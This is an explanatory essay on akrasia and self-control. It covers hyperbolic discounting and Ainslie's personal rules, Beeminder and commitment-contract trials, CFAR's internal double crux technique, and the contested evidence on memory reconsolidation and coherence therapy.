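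Not everyone's choices fit this curve. In studies of financial decisions, about half of adults are better described by an exponential curve, which produces no such reversals. Hyperbolic discounting also explains only one of Maud's two problems. It explains why she might prefer at eleven to get up and at six to stay in bed. If she still judges at six that she ought to get up, the theory also needs to explain why her judgment differs from her valuation.

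### Ainslie's bargaining selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a person as a series of selves with partly conflicting interests. The self on day 0 wants the 100, and the self on day 10 wants the 60. Neither can give the other orders, but they can bargain through personal rules such as "no dessert on weekdays".

A rule helps because it combines many choices into one. Suppose a person must choose every ten days between a reward of 60 and a later reward of 100. On day 9, the smaller reward is worth 30 to her and the larger one 25, so she prefers the smaller. If she decides this choice and the next four together, the five smaller rewards are worth 41.0 and the five larger ones 41.5, so she prefers to wait. By day 10, the smaller reward is so attractive that she would prefer to wait only if she were deciding far more than five choices together.

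But on day 9 she would like an exception even better. Taking the smaller reward this once and the larger one on the other four occasions is worth 46.5. In Ainslie's account, she holds back because she treats her present choice as evidence of how she will choose later. If she makes an exception today, she has less reason to expect to keep the rule next time. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but may lose the other's cooperation.

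Ainslie illustrates the point with a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. If an angel told her that she would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she did now, refusing the cigarette would be pointless. If the angel told her that she would never smoke again after today, the cigarette would be harmless. She has a reason to refuse only if her future is still open, so he concludes that the cigarette matters as a precedent. The example shows that a precedent can give her a reason to refuse, but not that people who refuse do so for that reason. The laboratory evidence is thin, and people in experiments have been only modestly more patient when asked to choose for a whole series at once.

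Ainslie uses "resolve" for an intention that such a stake holds in place. He contrasts it with suppression, keeping one's attention off a temptation or refusing to reconsider. Suppression takes constant effort and tends to fail once the person reopens the question. Resolve can be nearly effortless if the rule leaves no room for argument. For example, Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath report no urge to smoke that day, although they have strong urges during the week.

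Resolve is fragile in a different way, because people who break a long abstinence often lose confidence in themselves and relapse. Maud can also always excuse herself by deciding that last night was unusually short, but she may find it harder to persuade the neighbour who is holding the $30.

Ainslie's selves are successive, unlike Sotala's subagents, which exist at the same time and may want different things. A single system of valuation, applied on different days, is enough to produce all the bargaining in the example.

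### How Beeminder works

Daniel Reeves and Bethany Soule built Beeminder, an online service, on this reasoning. According to the Beeminder Wiki's *What Is Beeminder?*, a user picks a goal and a rate, such as running ten miles a week, and the site draws a red line on a graph. She reports her progress by hand or lets another service report it. If she falls on the wrong side of the line, Beeminder charges her the amount she has pledged.

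The pledge normally starts at $5 and rises with each failure to $10, $30, $90 and eventually $7,290, according to Beeminder's *How much do I pledge on my goals?*, though users can set a lower cap. Raising the pledge in steps helps find out how large a penalty a person needs. If the rewards in the example were in dollars, the person would give in at $5 and again at $10, because the smaller reward would still be worth $55 and then $50 to her after the penalty. At $30 she would wait.

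Users can make a goal easier or abandon it, but the change takes effect only after a week. Beeminder chose this delay partly because of a study in which online grocery shoppers ordered more ice cream and fewer vegetables for the next day than for the next week. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz suggested that people avoid binding themselves because their tastes and opportunities may change. Beeminder addresses this concern by never committing users for more than a week.

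A week is long enough in the example, where her preference reverses two days before the smaller reward. But if the 100 came thirty days after the 60, her preference would reverse 44 days before the 60, and she could cancel her goal early enough to take it. The benefits of exercise and saving can take months to arrive, so this is a weakness, at least in theory. Reeves replies from experience that people who struggle with a goal want to be let off today but expect to keep to it by next week.

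Beeminder depends heavily on its users' honesty. Before charging anyone, it sends an email asking whether the failure was legitimate, and it cancels the charge if the user says it wasn't. With a goal such as drinking less coffee, a user could succeed by forgetting to enter any cups, so the site assumes a bad day until the user enters a number. According to Beeminder's *Pricing*, users who stay on track can pay nothing. The company therefore makes some of its money when users fail at goals it is supposed to help them meet.

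### Do all theories recommend the same remedy?

In April 2021, soon after Alexander published his Bayesian model of willpower, Reeves argued on Beeminder's blog that all theories of akrasia converge in practice. A pledge brings a distant consequence nearer if the problem is that people give too much weight to immediate ones, and it adds evidence if the problem is that conscious judgment supplies too little, as in Alexander's model. Reeves admitted that this conclusion was "suspiciously convenient" for him and asked for any technique that made sense only under Alexander's theory.

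Alexander's post had already suggested that if dopamine sets the weight of evidence in the brain, a stimulant could get a student to do her homework without any change in her incentives. Reeves mentioned such drugs only briefly, as support for the theory.

The theories also imply different commitment devices. A purely habitual action does not depend on the value of its outcome, so a fine for checking the phone should do little until the person notices that she is reaching for it, whereas leaving the phone in another room should work immediately.

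Sotala's account of protectors differs most from Reeves's claim. Eric agrees to everything because refusing feels dangerous. If he pledged $90 to refuse one request a week, the money might outweigh the fear and he might start refusing. But he would still be afraid, and on Sotala's model another protector might start making him ill on days when he had to refuse. Sotala would instead have him find out whether the danger still exists. Reeves could answer that the discomfort of refusing is itself an immediate consequence that Eric overweights, but even if that is true, a fine is not necessarily the best treatment for it.

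Reeves's claim is easier to defend if he means only that a large enough penalty will change most people's behaviour, whatever the cause of their akrasia. Field trials can test whether people will accept such penalties and whether they benefit from them.

### Savings, smoking and the gym

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its only attraction was the lock, and 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the account than in a control group, a difference equal to about 81% of clients' average savings before the experiment.

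Half of the locked accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and the estimated average effect was significant only at the 10% level. A third group received a visit encouraging them to save in their ordinary accounts. On average, the locked account did not do clearly better than the visit, although clients offered the lock were about 6 percentage points more likely to increase their savings at all. The lock may also have helped some people for a reason unrelated to akrasia, by keeping money from their relatives.

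Smoking is a closer test, because the smoker is mainly protecting herself from her own later choices. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, had employees of the same bank approach smokers in the street. Those who signed a contract paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. The average signer put in 550 pesos, roughly what six months of cigarettes cost.

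Only 11% of smokers accepted the offer. At six months, the group that received the offer was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. A surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake, found a difference of 3.4 to 5.7 points. This is substantial, since only 9% to 15% of the control group had quit by then. But 66% of the people who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits. They resemble the person in the example whose penalty was 20, and had deposited less than those who succeeded. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman advised it.

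*Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) reports a gym trial in which a commitment contract followed an ordinary reward. According to an American Economic Association summary, some employees of a large American company earned $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to $30 a week, for four weeks. The researchers then invited some of them to stake their own money on continuing for two more months. The reward alone had only small lasting effects, but the researchers could still detect a difference several years later among employees who were also offered the contract.

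Contract length also seems to matter. In *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts*, Bhattacharya, Garber and Goldhaber-Fiebert randomly nudged more than 4,000 people seeking exercise contracts towards a length of 8 or 20 weeks. Those nudged towards 20 weeks chose longer contracts and met their goals more often. Since everyone in the trial was looking for a contract, it can't show how they would have done without one.

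These results suggest that a minority of people know they will be tempted and sensibly pay to prevent it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested that interpretation in a study of gym attendance with 1,248 people. They offered some contracts that rewarded going often and others that rewarded going rarely. Someone who fears her own laziness should want only the first kind. About half of the people who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer.

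Many people who accepted the contracts had apparently done so without much thought, or because they were unsure what they wanted. Accepting a contract had little to do with how inconsistent a person's choices were over time, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers told people about their inconsistency. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that a simple payment per visit could have raised attendance as much at less cost to them.

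Carrera's result is a serious problem for anyone who treats demand for commitment as evidence of self-knowledge. Ashraf and colleagues had found that people who gave inconsistent answers about money now and money later were more likely to open a locked account, but the link was statistically clear only for women. Carrera's result does not negate the effects on smoking or exercise, however, because a contract can get someone to the gym even if she signed it carelessly.

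### Does binding make the conflict worse?

Critics who think in terms of subagents object that a pledge is a threat by one part of the mind against another. Some of them argue on LessWrong that an overruled part trusts the rest of the mind less and resists harder next time. For example, a student who takes on an extra course despite her reluctance might procrastinate, set herself a deadline, procrastinate more and fail. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Matt Goldenberg similarly complains that timers and blocking software helped him focus for a while but led to tension and burnout.

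The part that does the binding may not be the wiser one, either. A post on Beeminder's forum, *Maybe Beeminder isn't primarily a tool for helping you stick to your goals?*, compares Beeminder to a press secretary who forces the president to carry out every campaign promise. This resembles Alexander's older picture of the conscious mind as a public relations office. If Maud resolved to get up at six mainly because it sounded disciplined, and she needs the sleep, snoozing may be a better decision than following her plan.

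Binding invites evasion, and Beeminder offers a "Weaselproof Me" setting under which it may ask users to prove their excuses. *Beeminding for fun and profit* (2013) praises the site's concrete short-term targets, such as writing 1.3 pages of a paper today. A user could meet that target by pasting in old text. It is simpler to say that the pledge counts old pages as well as new ones than to describe this as a reluctant part of the user finding a way around the pledge.

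The defenders answer that binding can end a struggle. A Beeminder user on the blog Rationally Speaking (2012) reported only limited success over the medium term, but said that with $30 at stake, exercising "ceases to be a big psychological fight with yourself". Ainslie would expect this when a rule leaves nothing to argue about. In a 2022 post, Beeminder collected similar replies to the charge of "self-blackmail". One user pointed out that library fines and parking tickets would be blackmail too, and another said that changing one's surroundings is much easier than changing one's personality. Reeves had recruited these people through Beeminder's mailing list and chat server, so they probably included few users who had left in frustration, and he himself worried that he was in an echo chamber. He challenged critics to say concretely how else a person could align her short-term and long-term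 selves. They could suggest structured dialogue between the parts, as in internal double crux.

The trials offer some evidence against one version of the objection, that binding generally makes the opposing part more resistant. If it did, people should do worse than before once the penalty ended. The smokers had nothing at stake after six months, and the gym contracts lasted only two months, yet both groups were still doing better than their comparison groups long afterwards. But these results are averages, so the contracts could still have backfired for some people. Nobody reports whether the two-thirds of signers who kept smoking found their next attempt harder.

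The same results also suggest that binding can reduce the underlying conflict. If the conflict had been just as strong when the penalty ended, the old behaviour should have returned. Craving may have faded with abstinence, or exercise may have become a habit or a pleasure, leaving people with less to overcome. This might have happened without their ever asking a part of themselves what it wanted.

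A better test would be to ask people whether they feel real opposition to a task or merely keep putting it off, then randomly assign half of each group to a pledge. The researchers would have to record what else went undone during the pledge and what happened after it ended. If Sotala is right about protectors, people who feel opposition should finish the task and run into trouble elsewhere, as Eric did. If discounting is the whole explanation, a pledge of the right size should work equally well for both groups.

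## Internal double crux: a dialogue between conflicting parts

Internal double crux (IDC) is a structured dialogue, usually on paper, in which one person writes for each side of an inner conflict in turn. Someone can pledge money to finish her thesis without knowing why she has been avoiding it, but IDC is for people who want to find out. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. According to CFAR (2025), it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then went quiet until mid-2025.

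The technique borrows its name and form from double crux, a method for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about a position if it proved false. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien gives the example of someone who supports school dress codes because she believes they reduce distraction and soften class differences. If she learned that they did neither, she might give up the position, or she might discover an unstated reason for it. *training regime day 9 double crux* defines a double crux as a crux for both people that one believes and the other rejects.

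Suppose one parent wants school uniforms because she thinks they prevent bullying, and another opposes them because he thinks they don't. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about bullying, they can stop arguing about uniforms and look for evidence about bullying. Sabien considers the method a success once both agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't, even if they still disagree about whether uniforms prevent it.

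One commenter had tried double crux with several rationalists on a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. None of them knew any medicine, but they searched for cruxes among their existing beliefs instead of opening a textbook. This could happen even more easily in IDC, where both sides draw on only one person's knowledge.

### The procedure

The LessWrong version of the handbook chapter, *Internal Double Crux*, divides the dialogue into steps:

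1. Find an internal disagreement, such as a feeling that one should be doing something else.
2. Draw two dots on a sheet of paper, one for each side, and give each side a name it would accept.
3. Take up the point of view of whichever side feels more urgent, and write down one thing that the other side is failing to take into account.
4. Switch to the other point of view, and write down something true in what the first side said.
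5. Without switching back, add one thing that the first side is missing.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, switching sides each time, until the disagreement dissolves or turns into a different one.

The writer also moderates. She writes down outbursts, then brings the dialogue back to the rules. Sabien compares the two sides to angry kindergarteners, whom an adult can force to stop fighting, but only while the adult is in the room. Some of the Philippine smokers were still not smoking months after their deposits were settled, which counts somewhat against this, since force seems to have had a lasting effect on them.

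A hypothetical student, Lena, opens her thesis every evening but ends up cleaning the kitchen. She feels she should be writing, so she has an internal disagreement to work on. She first names the two sides "finish the thesis" and "slack off". Someone who wanted a free evening wouldn't call it slacking, so she renames the second side "have my evenings".

Lena starts with the wish for free evenings, which feels more urgent. She writes that she has already worked all day and gets nothing done at night anyway. For the thesis side, she concedes that four evenings this week produced two paragraphs, and adds that her funding ends in June. For the evenings side, she concedes that the deadline is real and that cleaning the kitchen isn't much of a rest. She adds that she feels sick whenever she opens the file, because her supervisor harshly criticized the last draft.

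So the conflict was not mainly about evenings. Sabien says a deeper problem usually emerges this way, and suggests starting again on a new sheet. Lena names the new sides "show her the draft" and "wait until it's good". For waiting, she writes that she couldn't bear another meeting like the last one. For showing the draft, she concedes that the meeting was humiliating, but adds that the supervisor took twenty minutes to find a gap in the argument that Lena had missed for three months. For waiting again, she concedes that she probably won't find the next gap alone, but adds that a supervisor who keeps seeing bad drafts won't write her a good reference.

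Lena now has a double crux. If rough drafts lower her supervisor's opinion of her, even the side that wants to show the draft would rather wait. If they don't, the other side loses its main reason for waiting. She can't settle this by thinking about it, but she can find out with little effort. She decides to send two pages on Friday, labelled as a rough outline, and to ask how finished a chapter should be before her supervisor reads it. If the reply is encouraging, she will send the whole chapter two weeks later. If it isn't, she will show the chapter to another student first. In the meantime, she will stop work at eight each evening.

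*Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) advises checking such a resolution for unspoken hesitations. Lena imagines pressing "send" and notices that she dreads waiting all weekend for the reply, so she moves the email to Monday.

The dialogue worked because Lena's conflict depended on a question of fact. Sabien's rationale for IDC assumes that inner conflicts generally do. On this view, if someone wants to get good at running but never wants to leave the couch, one of her models of the world implies that running serves her goals and another implies that it doesn't, and they can't both be right. A commenter objected that desires, unlike beliefs, often can't be right or wrong. Even if Lena knew that her supervisor was happy to read rough drafts, she might still want both a doctorate and free evenings, and would have to compromise. The dialogue might help her do that, but it wouldn't be correcting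 a mistake.

### Why it might work

IDC depends on a skill that people can learn from Focusing, the psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin's practice for putting vague feelings into words. A person attends to her overall sense of a problem, which Gendlin called a felt sense, then tries out a description and checks whether it fits. Lena might try "tired" for what she feels when the file opens, notice that it isn't quite right, and settle on "sick". Without that check, she could have written a plausible speech about tiredness and never reached the subject of her supervisor. A description that fits is good evidence of what she feels, but weaker evidence of its cause.

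In aversion factoring, another technique in the handbook, a person lists everything she finds unpleasant about a task and deals with each item separately, so the technique doesn't require two sides. She changes the task if the unpleasantness reflects a real problem, and otherwise tries to get used to it. Lena's list might include slow reference software, a cold study and the supervisor's comments. She could replace the software and buy a heater without any dialogue. The method suits a reluctance made up of several small annoyances, while IDC seems more useful when giving in to the reluctance would get her something she wants.

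In *Integrating disagreeing subagents* (2019), Sotala interprets a range of techniques as ways of resolving disagreements between subagents, and discusses why people don't always resolve them. On his model, two subagents can keep conflicting beliefs if the beliefs are rarely active together. Whenever Lena thinks of the draft, she may get scared and go to the kitchen before she remembers anything reassuring about her supervisor. The dialogue keeps both beliefs in mind long enough for her to compare them, and coherence therapy relies on a similar pairing. The dialogue should fail if one belief stays out of awareness, for instance because a protector makes it feel dangerous to consider. Sotala acknowledges that one could describe many of his examples as a single agent with conflicting beliefs.

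A commenter on Sabien's chapter described a kind of aversion that dialogue shouldn't be able to cure. Rationalists use the term "ugh field" for the aversion someone develops to a task they associate with pain or failure, and the commenter thought only rewarding experiences with the task could remove it. If Lena's nausea is of this kind, an encouraging reply from her supervisor might cure it, with or without the dialogue.

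### The evidence

The handbook rates its classes on a five-level confidence scale. IDC is at the lowest level, "preliminary/tentative", and Sabien states that it has no formal research backing. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of it since.

CFAR has studied its workshops as a whole. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys compared participants' survey answers from about a week before a four-day workshop with their answers about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 completed the second. The share of working time in which people felt like doing the task at hand, the result most relevant to akrasia, rose from 56% to 63% (*d* = 0.24). Participants also felt less stuck in life (*d* = 0.31) and found their emotions more of a help and less of a hindrance (*d* = 0.41). Their working hours and income did not change.

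The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to keep willing participants away for a year. Keys looked for other explanations of the improvements. The people who didn't answer the second survey may have benefited less, but when CFAR followed up with participants from two workshops until 88% had answered, the average effect was no smaller than in the whole sample. Participants might also have simply matured over time, but those who answered after fifteen months hadn't improved more than those who answered after six.

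That last check can't rule out regression to the mean, in which people measured at an unusually bad time tend to be doing better later. Someone who came to a workshop during a bad month could have recovered well within six months. Dan Keys's main evidence against this was a poll of CFAR staff, who thought that participants tended to arrive at a slightly better time than usual. Keys also concedes that the workshops teach people to see emotions as helpful, which may have affected their answers more than it improved their lives. A small randomised trial in 2012 had found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems, which makes it somewhat more likely that the workshops had some effect. Keys later wrote that CFAR was still collecting similar measures.

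Even a large randomised trial of the workshops would provide little evidence about IDC, because it is only one of 13 core classes in the 2021 handbook. Participants also meet new people and may change their lives for reasons unrelated to any technique.

Psychologists have tested a technique much like IDC, the two-chair dialogue of Gestalt therapy, in which a client changes seats to speak for each side of a conflict while a therapist guides her. Greenberg and Webster (1982) followed 31 people through a six-week programme for conflicts about a decision. Clients whose critical side softened during the dialogue ended up less undecided and less anxious than the others, though they may have had easier conflicts to begin with. Clarke and Greenberg (1986) randomly assigned 48 people to two sessions of two-chair dialogue, two sessions of problem-solving, or a waiting list. The dialogue reduced indecision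 more than either alternative.

The second trial is encouraging, but it is small, and its participants had a therapist to stop them from favouring one side. They were also undecided, whereas an akratic person, by Davidson's definition, has already judged which option is better. A method that helps people decide might therefore not change what she does. The method would help if her judgment had ignored something important, as Lena's had.

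The rest of the evidence is personal testimony. Sabien had taught IDC to well over a hundred people, had seen it greatly help more than a dozen of them, and had heard no negative reports. *internalizing internal double crux* credits the technique with solving several long-standing problems within two weeks, including a phobia of bees and flies. A phobia is at least easy to check, but two weeks is too short to show that it won't return.

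### What can go wrong

A person may invent the parts she is trying to reconcile, as Eby's comparison of the brain to a chatbot suggests. A commenter who helped develop a later method, the Internal Communication Framework, argued that many inner conflicts don't naturally have two sides and that IDC pushes the parts into two coalitions. The framework instead recommends a kind and curious conversation that doesn't assume what parts there are. Sabien replied that the chapter already recommends this attitude.

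Sabien's handbook also treats the talk of parts as an optional metaphor. People who dislike it can imagine fully accepting each point of view in turn and notice what objections come up. Similar concerns apply to IFS, the source of some of IDC's ideas. In Salon's *Breaking down to not break down* (2024), an interviewee, Brownstone, considers IFS probably harmless for many clients who are generally doing well, but possibly harmful for some. Lena could check her conclusion from the dialogue by seeing whether she finds it easier to write something her supervisor will never read.

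The moderator may also be biased, since Lena referees a dispute in which she already wants one side to win. Her first choice of names showed this bias. Sabien recommends giving each side a name it might choose for itself, and giving extra support to the side the moderator sympathizes with less. IDC is for people who feel torn, not for talking oneself into a decision already made. Sabien has several times seen people choose the option that had seemed less virtuous because they came to think it was better. The commenter from the Internal Communication Framework doubted that the rules go far enough, because they mostly rely on whichever part is already in charge to be fair.

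Anna Salamon, a CFAR co-founder who says she developed IDC, describes a bias among its teachers in *Comment reply*. She led many people through a 90-minute dialogue about whether the risk from AI was real. She was trying to improve their reasoning, but she admits she featured the exercise prominently in some workshops largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take the risk seriously. Participants can be steered even when they follow every rule if teachers select a technique for the conclusions people reach with it.

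Salamon's other concern is false agreement. She suspects that IDC often let people's verbal reasoning overpower less verbal parts of the mind, even when that reasoning was wrong. A man she calls Bob had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After an IDC session with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out, and he returned to the work. About a year later he burnt out again. Salamon has several similar stories about other people and other conflicts.

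Sabien had taught IDC to about a dozen groups of thirty without hearing of this problem, and said that Salamon had later developed a different version. A former participant remembered learning from the class to listen to non-verbal parts, the opposite of what Salamon feared. But Bob was also pleased with his session, so anyone who asked him soon afterwards would have counted it as a success. Another commenter said that CFAR had dropped IDC from its main workshop, but Sabien could not confirm this. CFAR's *november 2025 workshop pilot program* describes the first such workshop since 2022 as a mix of classic and new material, which leaves open whether IDC was included.

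To guard against false agreement, Sabien recommends learning Focusing first, letting a side scribble or draw if it has no words, and checking how each side feels instead of relying on a convincing story. Bob might have passed these checks, because he did feel better. He could also have returned to the work for a month and watched for the signs that had preceded his first burnout. Lena does a similar trial when she sends two pages before the whole chapter.

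## Memory reconsolidation and coherence therapy

Bob felt better after his IDC session but burnt out again about a year later. Therapists see many such relapses. *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* (Ecker, Ticic and Hulley, 2012) argues that they happen because most treatments teach a person a new response but leave the old one in memory, where it can return. The book claims that a therapist can instead erase the old emotional learning through memory reconsolidation. When someone reactivates a memory, it becomes changeable for a time before the brain stores it again, and a new experience during that time can alter it.

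Their method is coherence therapy, in which "coherence" means that a symptom makes sense once one knows the belief behind it, not that a person's preferences are orderly. Sotala summarised the book on LessWrong in October 2019, and several readers there said it had changed how they worked on their own problems. But LessWrong's reference page *Memory Reconsolidation* describes the link between reconsolidation and therapy as speculation.

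That caution is reasonable, because the book's argument requires that reconsolidation exists, that therapists can reliably trigger it in people, and that it is the reason clients improve. The evidence for each of these claims is weaker than for the one before.

### Richard's self-doubt

According to Ecker and colleagues, intense emotional experiences leave people with unconscious beliefs about what is dangerous and how to avoid it. They describe a client, Richard, who did well at work but was full of self-doubt whenever he wanted to speak in a meeting. His therapist asked him to imagine making a confident comment and notice what he felt. He felt uncomfortable because it made him feel like his domineering father. As a child, Richard had come to believe that confident people are arrogant and hated for it. His self-doubt kept him from becoming one of them, much as a protector would in Sotala's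 model.

Finding this belief didn't remove it. Richard agreed that it explained his silence but felt as anxious as before. Then, at another meeting, he kept a useful idea to himself and heard a colleague confidently propose the same thing, and nobody seemed to mind. In his next session, the therapist had him picture that scene several times while feeling his old certainty that people hate confidence. When the therapist later read the old belief aloud to check, it no longer troubled Richard, and he found it a little strange that it ever had.

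Ecker and colleagues consider a belief erased only if its old triggers no longer produce the feeling, the symptom has stopped, and the client needs no effort to keep it away. They also think the contradicting experience has to feel true to the client, so a therapist's reassurance may not be enough. For example, a client named Tómas longed to be understood by someone important to him. His therapist's empathy couldn't contradict his belief that nobody understood him, because he was paying for it.

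The pairing seems to conflict with workspace theory, in which only one content is broadcast at a time. One reader told Sotala that he couldn't hold two beliefs in mind at once, only switch between them. Sotala replied that clients in the book's transcripts often seem to alternate too, and that this is probably fine as long as they notice the discrepancy. He suggested that if they don't notice one, they may have found the wrong belief. For example, a man who seems to believe that he always fails may really believe that jealous people hurt anyone who succeeds, and remembering his successes would not contradict that belief.

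This is sensible advice for a client, but it makes the theory hard to test. The therapist can take a symptom's disappearance as evidence of having found the right belief, and its persistence as a sign that the right belief is still hidden. The theory therefore needs support from experiments in which researchers know what the subject learned because they taught it.

### Nader's rats

In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. They later played the tone as a reminder and injected anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. In later tests, the rats behaved as if they had forgotten the danger, whether the reminder came 1 day or 14 days after the training. But rats that received the drug without the reminder stayed afraid, and so did rats that received it six hours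 after the reminder.

These two control groups are the main reason to believe in reconsolidation. If the drug had worked by damaging the amygdala, it should also have worked without the reminder or after the delay. The result suggests that recalling a fear makes it unstable for a few hours, during which the brain needs new proteins to store it again.

Other laboratories have found similar effects in several species, but the effect is less dependable than the early reports suggested. A Belgian group ran seven experiments in which they injected rats with propranolol, anisomycin or similar drugs around the time of a reminder, and the rats stayed afraid. The drugs had their other usual effects, so the doses were not too weak. However, the group used ordinary injections, whereas Nader infused the drug into the amygdala. *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens,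 Sigwald and colleagues, 2020) also reports evidence of publication bias in research on animals' fear of places. Reconsolidation probably occurs, but experiments that combine a reminder with a drug often fail to show it.

### Propranolol and the startle reflex

Because researchers can't inject anisomycin into people's brains, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, used propranolol pills, which block some effects of the stress hormone noradrenaline. On the first day, participants saw two pictures of spiders and got shocks with one of them. On the second day, 20 people took propranolol and 20 took a placebo, and everyone in these two groups saw the picture paired with shocks once. Another 20 took propranolol but saw no picture.

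On the third day, the researchers measured how strongly people blinked at a sudden loud noise, since fear makes this reflex stronger. The placebo group and the people who had taken propranolol without the reminder still blinked harder when the dangerous picture was on the screen. In the group that received both propranolol and the reminder, the difference between the two pictures disappeared. It didn't come back even after unexpected shocks, which normally revive a fear.

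Although the paper's subtitle uses the word "erasing", Kindt and colleagues write that the apparently erased memory might still exist but be impossible to retrieve, and that no behavioural test could distinguish erasure from failed retrieval.

The study also fits Richard's case less well than it first appears to. Propranolol removed the reflex but didn't change how much people expected a shock, which they rated throughout the third day. Richard stopped expecting people to hate him, which is a change in the kind of conscious prediction that the drug didn't affect. Ecker and colleagues could answer that his emotional belief was distinct from his conscious expectations, but the experiment still doesn't show that such a belief can be erased.

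### Schiller's reminder and the replications

Coherence therapy uses no drugs, so behavioural studies would be better evidence for it than drug studies. The usual behavioural treatment for a learned fear is extinction, in which a person meets the feared thing repeatedly and nothing bad happens. The fear fades but often returns with time, in a new place or after a new fright. The standard explanation is that extinction creates a second memory, of safety, which inhibits the first. Marie Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that rats did not relapse in these ways if they had a single reminder shortly before extinction. The researchers proposed that the reminder had made the original memory changeable, so extinction rewrote it.

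Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported the same result in people in 2010. Participants learned that one of two coloured squares sometimes came with a shock to the wrist. The next day, one group saw that square once as a reminder, waited ten minutes and then went through extinction. A second group waited six hours between the reminder and extinction, and a third went through extinction without a reminder. A day later, the researchers measured fear by how much participants sweated. Fear returned in the six-hour group and the group without a reminder, but not in the ten-minute group. When some participants came back a year later, the pattern still held.

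Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, tried to repeat the experiment exactly. When they applied the published rules for excluding participants who hadn't learned the fear or hadn't lost it during extinction, they had to discard far more people than Schiller had reported. Schiller's group then supplied different rules and published a correction in 2018, which said they had actually decided whom to exclude by judging the skin recordings while collecting and analysing the data. Even the corrected rules didn't match those decisions, since nine people the group had excluded qualified for inclusion and three it had included did not.

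This is a serious flaw, because researchers who can see the results while choosing whom to count can unintentionally produce an effect. Chalkia and colleagues used the rules that Schiller's group gave them and recruited 246 people to end up with 62 in each of two groups. That gave them a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the average size in earlier human studies, but they found none. The measure of fear rose overnight by 0.21 in people who had the reminder and by 0.16 in people who didn't (*d* = 0.17), so the small difference was in the wrong direction. Unexpected shocks revived the fear about equally in both groups.

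The rest of the literature is mixed. The experiment in *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (2012) succeeded with unpleasant sounds instead of shocks, but Golkar, Bellander and colleagues (2012), in *Are fear memories erasable?*, found no benefit in two experiments. A 2016 meta-analysis found a small to moderate benefit in people, though smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, reviewed 242 articles on how fear returns after extinction, and noted that non-drug methods have been slow to reach clinical trials despite promising experiments.

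Defenders reply that reconsolidation happens only under certain conditions. The review *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025) emphasises timing and surprise (the reminder must differ from what the person expects). That would suit coherence therapy, which is built around a surprising contradiction. But in *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* (2022), changing people's expectations with words did not help. Chalkia and colleagues add that looking for special conditions makes little sense until someone has shown that the original effect is real.

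Even a successful experiment may not involve reconsolidation. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) reports three experiments in which a reminder before extinction kept fear from returning. But the benefit appeared shortly after the training and depended on a part of the prefrontal cortex that the researchers could disrupt with magnetic pulses. They concluded that this early benefit probably has a different cause from the longer-lasting one.

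### Spiders and trauma

A fear learned yesterday in a laboratory may differ from one held since childhood. Soeter and Kindt found that people with a milder fear of spiders became willing to approach a tarantula after one brief encounter and a dose of propranolol, while people who took a placebo did not improve. Kindt's group then tried the method on 69 people with a diagnosable phobia, as reported in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025). Participants stood at an open tarantula tank and put their hands on a glass box in front of it, then took propranolol or a placebo. Some encountered spiders again two days later. Others, who had all taken propranolol, encountered them again only after four weeks.

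At first, propranolol did no better than the placebo, because both groups improved a lot. Over the following year, the people who had taken propranolol and met spiders again within two days approached the tarantula more than the placebo group did. The data were about 35 times more likely if the groups differed than if they didn't, though only 51 people returned for the last test. People who had taken propranolol but waited four weeks did no better than the placebo group.

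If the drug had erased the fear, the fear should have stayed away whether people next encountered a spider after two days or after four weeks. Peters and colleagues suggest that people need to discover soon after taking the drug that they can cope. They also acknowledge that no measurement can show whether reconsolidation took place in a human brain. So when an experiment fails, a researcher can always suppose that the memory never became changeable, just as a therapist can suppose that the client found the wrong belief.

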